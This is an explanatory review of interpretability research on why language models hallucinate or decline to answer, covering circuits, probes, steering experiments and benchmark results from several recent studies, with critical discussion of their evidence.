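Lindsey and colleagues say the circuit could support a simple form of self-knowledge, but the model may only be guessing what it is likely to know from the people or things in the question. The known-answer features also seem to cover more than familiar names, and the study leaves open how the model computes them. The researchers conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for self-knowledge.

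The study also can't show how common this kind of error is. Lindsey and colleagues examined one natural hallucination in detail, and attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist. Other hallucinations could have different causes, such as false information learned in training, which the model would likely not treat as missing.

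### How strong is the evidence?

Most of the interventions worked only with activations far above those on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. If these features alone controlled the choice, changes within their normal range should have altered the reply.

The tests were also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together, tried different layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some of the resulting changes in other features follow from the method itself. An intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so its effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. By that standard, the invented sports are stronger evidence than the accompanying fall in can't-answer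 activity.

In more general tests, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original model and the transcoder version, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The differences grew considerably over more layers, so the short connections in the can't-answer circuit are more trustworthy than a long chain of features would be.

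Because attribution graphs don't explain attention patterns, they can show that information about Karpathy's name reached the assistant's reply, but not why attention heads collected it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. Once sparse autoencoders have split the vectors at the current token and an earlier one into features, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors:

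score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j · M_ij + remaining terms

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the current token, b_j is the activation of feature j at the earlier token, and M_ij measures how strongly that pair attracts the head's attention. A negative term makes the head less likely to attend to the earlier token.

Given a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku copies the earlier name and predicts "Sally". Some of the attention heads responsible attended to "Sally" because of a feature that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When researchers removed this feature from those heads' attention scores, Haiku stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts instead. The same method could show whether Haiku's unfamiliar-name features also reduce attention to a name, as the unknown-entity feature does in Gemma 2 2B.

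### Why Gemma responded differently

Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate those of Ferrando and colleagues, but the two studies found the strongest effects in opposite kinds of features. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature had a strong effect and the known-entity feature only a slight one. In Haiku, the known-answer features readily made the model invent answers, but the unfamiliar-name features could not make it decline to answer about Jordan.

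Part of the difference may come from where the researchers intervened. Che and Li's tests suggest that much of the effect in Gemma came from steering the tokens just before the reply. At those tokens, an unknown-entity direction may act less like a detector of unfamiliar names and more like Haiku's can't-answer features, which did make an apology the most likely reply about Jordan. Nobody has shown that the two kinds of feature correspond, so this is only a possible explanation.

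The experiments also used different models and different ways of finding features. A sparse autoencoder direction from Gemma's base model might combine influences that the transcoder in Haiku splits among several groups of features.

### A preschooler and the square root of 27

A model can also say it doesn't know something it can work out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small experiment in which researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and called the question "a big math problem for grown-ups". When the researchers gave it no role, or told it that it was a graduate student, it correctly simplified the root to 3√3.

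The attribution graph suggests how the role changed the reply. The words "preschool student" activated features for children of that age, although the prompt mentioned neither an age nor a child. These led to features for speaking as a child or playing a role, which strengthened "I don't know". Steering with just the first of these features had a similar effect on the answer to another question. When asked its age, Haiku normally says that it is an AI made by Anthropic, but at three times the feature's strength it replied, "I'm 5 years old!"

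The difficulty of the problem also mattered, because a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" contributed to the path towards an unknown answer. This feature was not enough on its own to make the model decline, since it was also active for the graduate student, who answered. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answered. When the researchers activated it on that easier question, the preschooler became more likely to decline.

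Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result from a single graph, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Even without the graph, the replies show that a model can say it doesn't know an answer that it does know, since only the role in the prompt changed. The role strengthened the model's tendency to decline even though it could answer. This is the opposite of the Karpathy case, where recognizing a name weakened that tendency even though the model had no correct title ready. Researchers who use "I don't know" to measure what a model has learned therefore need to check whether the same model answers the question under a different instruction.

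## Which unknown facts does a model fail to recognise as unknown?

Haiku's mistake about Karpathy suggests that a model may invent an answer because recognising a name suppresses its default of declining, even when it lacks the requested fact. If this is the main cause, invented answers should mostly concern familiar subjects, and the activations behind them should resemble those behind correct answers. Both predictions hold for some invented answers, but many others concern names that the model has never seen.

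A model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to how accurately it can describe the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In all four, a linear probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models were also asked five times who each of 42 famous athletes was. The number of athletes described correctly in all five attempts was 0 for the smallest model and 19 for the largest. Some answers failed only because a length limit cut them off. Under a more lenient standard, the smallest model described 6 athletes correctly and the largest 33.

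### Wrong answers that draw on the subject

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears in texts that mention Chicago. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" wrongly uses this association to supply his birthplace. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an associated hallucination. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston but says that she was born in Portland, that is an unassociated hallucination.

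They tested the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

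The threshold is strict, since many correct answers necessarily fall below the average. Passing it also doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about the person, because a model that guesses a father's name from the family's surname depends on the person's name too.

In Llama, associated hallucinations resembled correct answers at each of the three steps of recall that Geva and colleagues described. Their vectors at the person's name were about as long as those for correct answers, while the vectors for unassociated hallucinations were about 5 percent shorter in layers 10 to 15. Attention then carried a similar amount of information from the name to the last token. By layer 25, last-token vectors from different questions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, compared with 0.5 for unassociated ones. The attention result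 partly follows from how the researchers sorted the answers. The vector lengths are better evidence, because blocking later attention to a name doesn't change the vectors at the name itself.

Associated hallucinations were also more common for well-known people. Among people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, they made up 1 percent of answers, and unassociated hallucinations made up 94 percent. Among those with the most page views, associated hallucinations made up 14 percent and unassociated ones 34 percent, so most wrong answers still did not depend strongly on the name.

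Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several methods distinguish each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
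| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

All five methods detected most unassociated hallucinations, but the answer's probability detected associated ones no better than chance. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed also worked less well for associated hallucinations. In Llama, this method had an AUROC of 0.62 for associated hallucinations and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

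### Training a model to decline

The same difference limits what a model can learn about when to decline. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, with the answers replaced by statements of ignorance, and 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged. On new questions, the fine-tuned model declined 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It declined only 28 percent of those that had led to associated hallucinations, close to the 29.5 percent rate for questions it had previously answered correctly.

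When Cheang and colleagues instead trained the model to decline on 1,000 associated hallucinations, it declined 33 percent of new questions of that kind and 23.5 percent of the unassociated kind. Examples of the harder kind were therefore not enough to teach the model to decline such questions reliably. The researchers attribute this to the positions of the vectors, because unassociated hallucinations form a cluster that training can connect to one reply, while associated ones are scattered among correct answers. The test used only 200 questions of each kind. The model also went through the training data only once, so longer training might do better.

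A misleading association can also come from just part of a name. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people and varied how strongly a surname predicted facts such as a person's university. At a strength of 0, surnames predicted nothing. At 0.9, the surname determined the fact 90 percent of the time, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random. They then trained the models to say "I don't know" about people who were not in the biographies.

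The stronger the link between surnames and facts, the less often the models declined to answer about new unknown people and the less accurately they recalled facts about known people. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. The models had never seen the new people, so their guesses must have come from familiar surnames rather than from confusion with known people. Such guesses are a by-product of useful learning, because a model that learns real patterns will also apply them to unknown people.

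Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in large models, including GPT-5, on a set of difficult factual questions. The models were more confident and consistent when the subject of a question and their answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles, even when the answer was wrong. In two open models, hallucination detectors performed barely above chance on the questions where the subject and answer appeared together most often. The number of shared articles is only a rough measure of what a model has learned to associate, but the result agrees with the controlled experiment.

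### Relations that supply an answer for any subject

Models tend to guess at some kinds of question, whatever name the question contains. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about made-up subjects, such as a landmark called Tedoso Hall, which one reply placed in the United States. The researchers suspected that models invent more answers when the relation between subject and answer is linear, meaning that one simple rule converts any subject's vector into the vector of its answer.

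Suppose each vector were a single number. Three landmarks have the values 1, 2 and 3, and their countries have the values 3, 5 and 7. The relation is linear because "double it and add 1" always gives the right country. Three people also have the values 1, 2 and 3, but their fathers have the values 7, 3 and 5. No linear rule fits these, so a model would have to learn each father separately. For an invented landmark with the value 2.2, the landmark rule still gives 5.4, which is close to the 5 of a real country, but for an invented person there is no rule to apply.

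Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the rule becomes

ô = W·s + b

where s is the subject's vector, ô is the predicted vector of the answer, and W and b are the same for every subject of that relation. Lu and colleagues fitted W and b on three quarters of the real examples of each relation and tested them on the rest. Their linearity score is

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

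where o is the true answer's vector. The score measures how much closer the rule gets to the direction of the true answer than the subject's vector already was. In their examples, it ranges from 0.62 for the head of a company to 0.94 for the country of a landmark.

They then wrote 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations and counted every specific answer as a hallucination. The table shows how often each model hallucinated and how strongly its hallucination rate correlated with linearity across the relations. The last two columns show the effect of changing the instructions.

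| Model | Invented, asked for a short phrase | Correlation with linearity | Invented, no instruction | Invented, told to answer only if it knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 27.2% | 0% |

All four models invented more answers when the relation was more linear. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rule gives the model a plausible candidate even when it has no information about the subject. When the relation is less linear, a candidate comes up less easily and the model is more likely to decline to answer. The models also answered more accurately about real subjects when the relation was more linear, so the same structure may help them both to recall facts and to invent them.

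The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not change the rule inside a model to see whether the model stopped inventing answers. The number of possible answers might also explain much of the pattern. There are far fewer countries than possible fathers, so a country is easier to guess. The association with linearity remained clear under five of six controls for the range of answers, but not under the control for the effective number of answers alone (p = 0.09). With only 15 relations, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

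The last column of the table shows that the models almost never invented an answer when told to answer only if they knew. The request for a short phrase therefore probably caused many of the invented answers, which also casts some doubt on the idea that these models failed to notice what they didn't know. But all the subjects in this test were fictional, so a model could get a perfect score by declining every question.

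### Facts that fine-tuning puts out of reach

A model can give a wrong answer even when it knows the fact. *HACK* (2025) examines cases in which a model consistently answers a direct question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty when the prompt has a different form. Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can cause similar failures on a larger scale by making it worse at recalling facts it does know.

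Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, looked for features involved in this loss. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven equally sized sets of questions. The share of facts unknown to the original model rose from 0 percent in the first set to 100 percent in the last. The training did not teach the models to decline, so nearly every wrong answer was a hallucination.

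MoRFI, short for Monotonic Relationship Feature Identification, then selects features in two stages:

1. **Find steady trends.** Measure the average activation of every sparse autoencoder feature in the middle layer of each fine-tuned model. Keep features that consistently rise or fall as the share of unknown facts grows, and check that the trend survives in 1,000 random resamples of the questions.
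2. **Test the effect.** Steer the model trained only on unknown facts with each remaining feature, in both directions. Keep those that raise accuracy, and tune the steering strength for the best of them.

The table shows accuracy on the questions used to choose the features. The last column gives the share of the difference between the two fine-tuned models that steering recovered.

| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | With the best single feature | Difference recovered |
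|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% | 38% |

Steering turned some hallucinations into correct answers, and the gains largely carried over to new questions. Steering with features that showed no trend mostly lowered accuracy. For the leading features, the model trained on known facts also gave 72 to 87 percent of the newly correct answers. Dimakopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the knowledge was still stored but had become harder to reach. These percentages are shares of the answers that steering recovered, not of all lost answers.

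It is less clear that steering repaired what fine-tuning had damaged. In Llama and Mistral, the best result came from suppressing a feature that fine-tuning had already weakened, which pushed the model further in the same direction as fine-tuning. The interventions were also about two to four times as large as the average shift in activations between the two fine-tuned models. Many of the gains were on questions about countries and capitals, and two of Llama's leading features respond to places. Such features may help with geographical answers without controlling access to facts in general.

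Attention to the subject may also contribute to the problem. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that learning new facts changes how much a model attends to a person's name when it begins its answer. Adding a small number of known facts late in training is meant to restore the earlier attention pattern and reduce hallucinations. If known-entity features stayed active while attention to the name weakened, the model would still treat the name as familiar even though it could not recall the fact. Neither study tested this.

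### Familiarity or recall?

Cheang and colleagues offer an alternative to the mistaken-recognition explanation. They argue that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. On this view, the activations behind the Chicago answer resemble those behind a correct answer because the model did recall a city, though the wrong one.

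The two explanations make different predictions about a famous person for whom the model retrieves nothing relevant. If a familiar name is enough to stop the model from declining, it should answer. If the signal depends on recall, the model should be able to detect that it retrieved nothing relevant. The Karpathy error fits both, because Haiku recognised the name and probably also drew on its association with deep learning.

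Cheang and colleagues' results don't distinguish between them either. In Llama, popularity alone separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the probe at the person's name. That probe might therefore detect little more than familiar names. A better test would be whether a probe can separate associated from unassociated hallucinations about equally famous people. If it could, it would be detecting something other than fame.

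The activations also reflect more than recall. The last-token probe reached 0.69 on associated hallucinations in Llama, which is too low to rely on but above chance. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes two sources of information about whether an answer is true. The first is what flows from the question to the answer, which tends to matter more for popular subjects, and the second is the answer the model has just generated, which tends to matter more for obscure ones. A check made before the model starts to answer would miss the second source.

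Neither explanation accounts for the answer about Tedoso Hall, since the model had no landmark to recognise and no fact to recall. The answer more likely came from the relation in the question, much as the relation heads in Pythia raised the scores of many countries whatever the subject. A model can also invent an answer because the question makes some answer easy to produce.

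## Why does a model answer when it carries signs that it should not?

In the chat version of Gemma 2B, a feature linked to missing information tended to be more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, yet the model declined none of those questions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a study from September 2026, traces how such a signal can be present without stopping an answer. It calls this unsupported commitment, where a model answers even though its activations indicate that it has no answer to give.

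### The commit-abstain margin

Before a model writes the first word of a reply, it has a logit for every token. The researchers compared the best opening for an answer with the best opening for a statement of ignorance:

margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any declining token

Only 17 tokens count as declining, among them "I", "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot". The researchers collected them from ten models' replies to 1,000 unanswerable questions, and annotators checked that each one began a real admission of not knowing. Every other token counts as answering. A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering.

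Qwen 3.5 4B answered one question that has no known answer. Its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely declining token, a margin of +3.25.

The margin is a difference between two logits, so it splits into one contribution per component:

margin = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K, where v_k = (u_answer − u_decline) · c_k

Here c_k is the output of attention head or MLP sublayer k, the two u vectors are the readout directions of the competing tokens, and κ stands for the remaining constants. A positive v_k pushes towards answering and a negative one towards declining. In the Qwen example, the earlier components together favoured answering, and the late layers reduced that lead but did not eliminate it.

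The researchers measured the margin in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are ones that nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Those in MuSiQue require combining several documents, one of which is missing.

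The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models carried signs of the difference. They still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, with the share ranging from 11 percent in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 percent in Gemma 3 4B.

### Finding the components with gates

To find the components behind the margin, the researchers gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. The model's own weights stayed fixed. They then adjusted all the gates together in three phases:

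1. Adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, add a pressure that opens every gate. If a gate stays closed anyway, the study labels its component abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the result of the first phase, add a pressure that closes every gate. If a gate stays open anyway, the study labels its component commitment-promoting.

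A component whose gate follows the pressure both times is irrelevant. To save computation, the researchers first picked 72 to 87 promising candidates per model. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it received the same label at least eight times.

The study calls the selected components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The circuit contained a median of 5.2 percent of a model's heads and MLP sublayers, ranging from 2.0 percent in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8 percent in Gemma 3 4B. Its contributions alone gave the margin the right sign in 88 percent of cases.

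### Early pushes and late corrections

The total contribution towards answering grew through the first 80 percent of the layers, even on unanswerable questions that the model went on to decline. On those questions, the total then fell sharply below zero. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90 percent of the way through the layers and fell too late to prevent an answer.

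In one example from the study, Llama 3.2 3B answered "yes" to an open research question about monitoring people with multiple sclerosis. The table groups the 20 circuit components that contributed most.

| Part of the network | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| Four circuit components in layers 10 to 18 | +0.78 |
| MLP sublayer in layer 19 | +8.27 |
| Fifteen circuit components in layers 21 to 27 | −4.52 |
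| Everything else | +3.41 |
| Margin | +7.94 |

A single MLP sublayer contributed more than the whole margin, and later components cancelled only about half of it. But the circuit doesn't always explain the error. When Ministral 3B answered a false-premise question about a Scottish election, its 20 leading circuit components added up to −5.22, which clearly favoured declining. The margin was +1.37 in favour of answering, so the rest of the network must have added about 6.6.

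Components that promote commitment also tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. At 60 percent of the depth, they outnumbered abstention-promoting components in all ten models, though by less than two to one in six of them. In Gemma 3 4B, the two groups' average positions differed by only 2 percent of the network's depth. The build-up and late fall of the total are therefore better evidence for the pattern than the positions of the labelled components.

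### Removing either group makes models answer more

The researchers removed each group of components and counted how often the margin changed sign. If the labels describe what the components do, removing abstention-promoting components should make models answer more often, and removing commitment-promoting ones should make them decline more often. The table gives the percentage of all test questions for which the sign changed.

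| Model | Abstention-promoting removed: decline to answer | Abstention-promoting removed: answer to decline | Commitment-promoting removed: decline to answer | Commitment-promoting removed: answer to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 6.6 | 9.5 | 45.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9.8 | 5.7 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.7 | 17.9 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.9 | 2.3 | 59.7 | 0.1 |
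| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 | 8.6 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 8.1 | 2.3 | 52.7 | 0.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2.9 | 17.5 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Phi-4 mini | 44.8 | 0.4 | 44.9 | 0.1 |
| Phi-4 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 3.3 |
| Mean | 17.1 | 7.8 | 31.7 | 3.4 |

Removing abstention-promoting components had the expected effect on average, but the average depends on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini. Across the other eight models, changes in the two directions almost balance. Removing commitment-promoting components had the opposite of the expected effect. Llama 3.1 8B had declined about 63 percent of the questions, and 60 percent of all questions switched to an answer, so it then answered nearly everything. (The figure for Llama 3.2 3B can't be exactly right, because that model had declined only about 54 percent to begin with.)

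The researchers propose that commitment-promoting components maintain the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, and that this difference collapses without them. The AUROC results partly support this. AUROC fell by 0.17 on average when they removed these components, compared with 0.07 for random sets of the same size and 0.03 for the abstention-promoting components. But the collapse doesn't explain why the model answers, because a model that can no longer tell the questions apart could just as well decline all of them.

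The way the gates label components offers a better explanation. A gate stays open if its component contributes more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whatever the sign of the contribution. A hypothetical component that adds 0 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones would therefore count as commitment-promoting, even though its only effect is to push the model to decline unanswerable questions. The study's appendix gives the reverse example, a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones and counts as abstention-promoting although it always favours an answer.

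If many commitment-promoting components are of the first kind, removing them takes away the push to decline. This would also explain why Qwen 3.5 4B's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.40. A value below 0.5 means that the margin was now usually higher on unanswerable questions, as we would expect if the remaining components favour answering questions that the model should decline.

The amplification results don't fully fit this explanation. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of commitment-promoting components by up to three, models declined fewer answerable questions (21 percent instead of 32) and answered more unanswerable ones (42 percent instead of 30). Amplifying abstention-promoting components had roughly the reverse effect. These results agree with the components' labels, but on questions that the model had wrongly declined, doubling the commitment-promoting components lowered the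 average margin in five of the ten models. The components' direct contributions evidently don't predict their total effect, because later layers respond to the change.

At much higher strengths, amplifying commitment-promoting components meant the model almost never declined, but it still answered many unanswerable questions when abstention-promoting components were amplified up to 1,000 times. The researchers conclude that the signal to decline is too weak to guarantee that the model declines. However, at such strengths the amplified output is far larger than everything else in the residual stream, and the disrupted network may rank almost any token first. Only 17 tokens count as declining, so nonsense is scored as an answer. This scoring could also inflate the number of switches to answering after components are removed. Reading the altered models' full replies and counting the same switches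 after random removals would show how much of the effect is real.

### A policy that reads the components

The circuit can be useful even if its labels are doubtful. The researchers trained a small neural network to classify questions as answerable or unanswerable, using the individual contributions v_k of the circuit's components. They call this network a policy because it determines when the model should decline to answer.

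On test questions, the policy was right 81.4 percent of the time, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin. It wrongly declined 12.7 percent of answerable questions, compared with 32.0 percent for the margin. A network trained on the same number of components outside the circuit averaged only about 69 percent accuracy, no better than the margin. The selected components therefore carry information that their sum obscures. Most of that information is easy to extract, since a linear classifier gained 10.6 points.

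The averages hide large differences between the benchmarks. The error rates in the table follow from the study's accuracy and recall figures.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, margin | Accuracy, policy | Unanswerable but answered, margin | Unanswerable but answered, policy | Answerable but declined, margin | Answerable but declined, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 70.7% | 92.3% | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
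| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.5% | 74.5% | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 70.4% | 77.4% | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| All | 69.2% | 81.4% | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

Most of the improvement comes from answering questions that the models had needlessly declined. Unsupported answers fell substantially only on KUQ, and they more than doubled on MuSiQue. The policy also benefited from training on labelled questions, whereas the margin used a fixed threshold of zero. The policy scored 6.9 points higher than the margin on two benchmarks that it had not trained on.

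In KUQ, questions about unsolved problems may also be worded differently from questions with known answers, in which case a classifier could tell them apart without access to the model. The study compared its policy with seven alternatives, but all of them used the model's outputs or activations.

### What the question text already predicts

Kazei made this check in November 2026 on three small models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B. The test set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some are about well-known facts, some are about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and the rest are mostly about events after training ended.

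Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff. It declined none of the obscure or well-known questions, even though it got 102 of the 153 obscure ones and 54 of the well-known ones wrong. Nearly every question about later events names a year, so the model seems to have declined because of the date rather than because of any internal sign that it lacked the fact. Its usual opening, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", fits this explanation.

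A probe on the model's last layer could tell upcoming refusals from wrong answers with 89.4 percent accuracy. Always guessing "wrong answer" would have scored 73.2 percent. A classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 82.0 percent, so the activations added 7.4 points to what the words alone could predict. When Kazei compared only questions about later events, which made it harder to separate the two groups by date, the activations added 9.6 points.

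The corresponding gain was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. For predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the activations added just 2.4 points across all questions, and on the obscure ones the probe did slightly worse than the text classifier.

The benchmark has flaws. An automated audit of the 400 least-checked questions flagged 22 with a wrong answer or false premise, 43 that were ambiguous and 63 groups of near-duplicates. The exact gains may change as a result, but the refusal probe and the correctness probe both still outperformed a text classifier when a stricter grader relabelled the replies.

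### From the first word to a finished refusal

Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B at the last token of the prompt. The table shows that stronger steering widens the gap between how often replies open like a refusal and how often they complete one. Steering strength is given as a multiple of the length of the residual stream vector, and each row covers 30 questions.

| Original reply and outcome after steering | No push | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
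|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that now open like a refusal | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answers that become complete refusals | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Correct answers that open like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Correct answers that remain correct | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

At the highest steering strength, every answer that had been correct opened like a refusal, but more than half still ended with the right fact. On one question that it had first got wrong, Qwen began its reply with "As of 2024" and then named another wrong film director. Steering in the opposite direction turned 77 percent of refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been suppressing correct answers.

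Three quite different directions had these effects. Kazei took one from the probe and another from a sparse autoencoder feature that promotes the word "As". He found the third by maximising the probability of the refusal openings. The angles between them ranged from 50 to 81 degrees, where 90 would mean that they had nothing in common. With each direction, about 30 percent of wrong answers became complete refusals. Without steering, forcing the model to begin with "As" gave 37 percent, and forcing "No" gave 27 percent. The test used only 30 questions, too few to distinguish these rates.

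The simplest explanation is that the directions work by changing the first word, and the model then continues as it normally would after that word. In Gemma 2 2B, a moderate push produced complete refusals for 30 to 40 percent of wrong answers, and a very strong push did so for 87 percent, so the size of the gap varies between models.

### Does a first-token measure capture the decision?

In an unaltered model, the first token usually indicates whether the full reply will answer or decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, the sign of the margin agreed with the full reply in 97.6 percent of cases. But the researchers classified full replies by matching set phrases, which can count a reply as declining even if it goes on to answer. Kazei found such replies in Llama 3.2 3B, a model that both studies tested. All 12 wrong answers that Kazei selected for steering began with a refusal-like phrase,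 such as "I'm not aware of", and then gave an invented fact.

The list of declining tokens also has to suit the model. Qwen3-1.7B usually starts a refusal with "As", which is not among the 17 tokens, so the margin would count most of that model's refusals as answers. The list came from other models and questions, and may work well for those. When the researchers tried larger lists and separate lists for each model, the size of the circuit and the effect of removing components hardly changed.

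A reply's opening is harder to interpret after an intervention. Normally, whatever leads a model to open with "I" also affects the rest of the reply. Kazei's results show that steering or ablation can change the opening without changing the rest. The margins after removing or amplifying circuit components therefore show how the model would begin, but not how many of those replies would end as an answer or a refusal.

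In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used complete replies instead. They let 16 models either answer or decline each question, then asked the declined questions again without the option to decline, to see how many each model would have answered correctly. From the two rounds they estimated a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

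When Pan and colleagues prompted models to be more cautious, the models declined more often, but the index changed much less than accuracy did. How often a model declines is therefore largely separate from how well it chooses which questions to decline. Model family was the best predictor of the index, and highly accurate models could still choose poorly. Kazei's Qwen would probably score badly on the index for facts from before its cutoff, since it never declined questions about them.

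### Claims about hallucination neurons

A circuit with 5 percent of a model's components is still large. In 2025, Gao and colleagues claimed that a tiny set of neurons, which are single units inside the MLP sublayers, both predicts hallucinations and helps cause them. In September 2026, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

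They asked each question ten times and kept only those that the model answered correctly every time or never. They then used a sparse classifier to separate the two groups with as few of Gemma's 348,160 neurons as possible, and it selected four to nine. These neurons predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on general trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches. The first half of the claim therefore held up, although the prediction was weak for web-search questions. The grading also counted refusals as errors, so the neurons may partly detect refusal rather than hallucination.

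Switching the neurons off had a small effect, and it lowered accuracy. If the neurons caused hallucinations, accuracy should have risen, or the model should at least have declined to answer more often. On trivia, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered it slightly, to 49.0 percent, and intervening on random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2 percent. The drop from switching the neurons off was thus only one point larger than the drop for random neurons, and Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the intervention harmed the model's other abilities. They take the drop as confirmation of a causal role because it was statistically significant.

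They also found no evidence that these particular neurons were special:

- 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected.
- When they resampled the training questions, the selected sets overlapped only moderately.
- A classifier that spreads its weight over many neurons ranked mostly different ones at the top.
- No neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets of questions.

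A classifier of this kind has to pick one neuron from a group of neurons that all carry nearly the same information, and small changes in the data can change its pick. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the model stores or uses that information in the chosen neuron.

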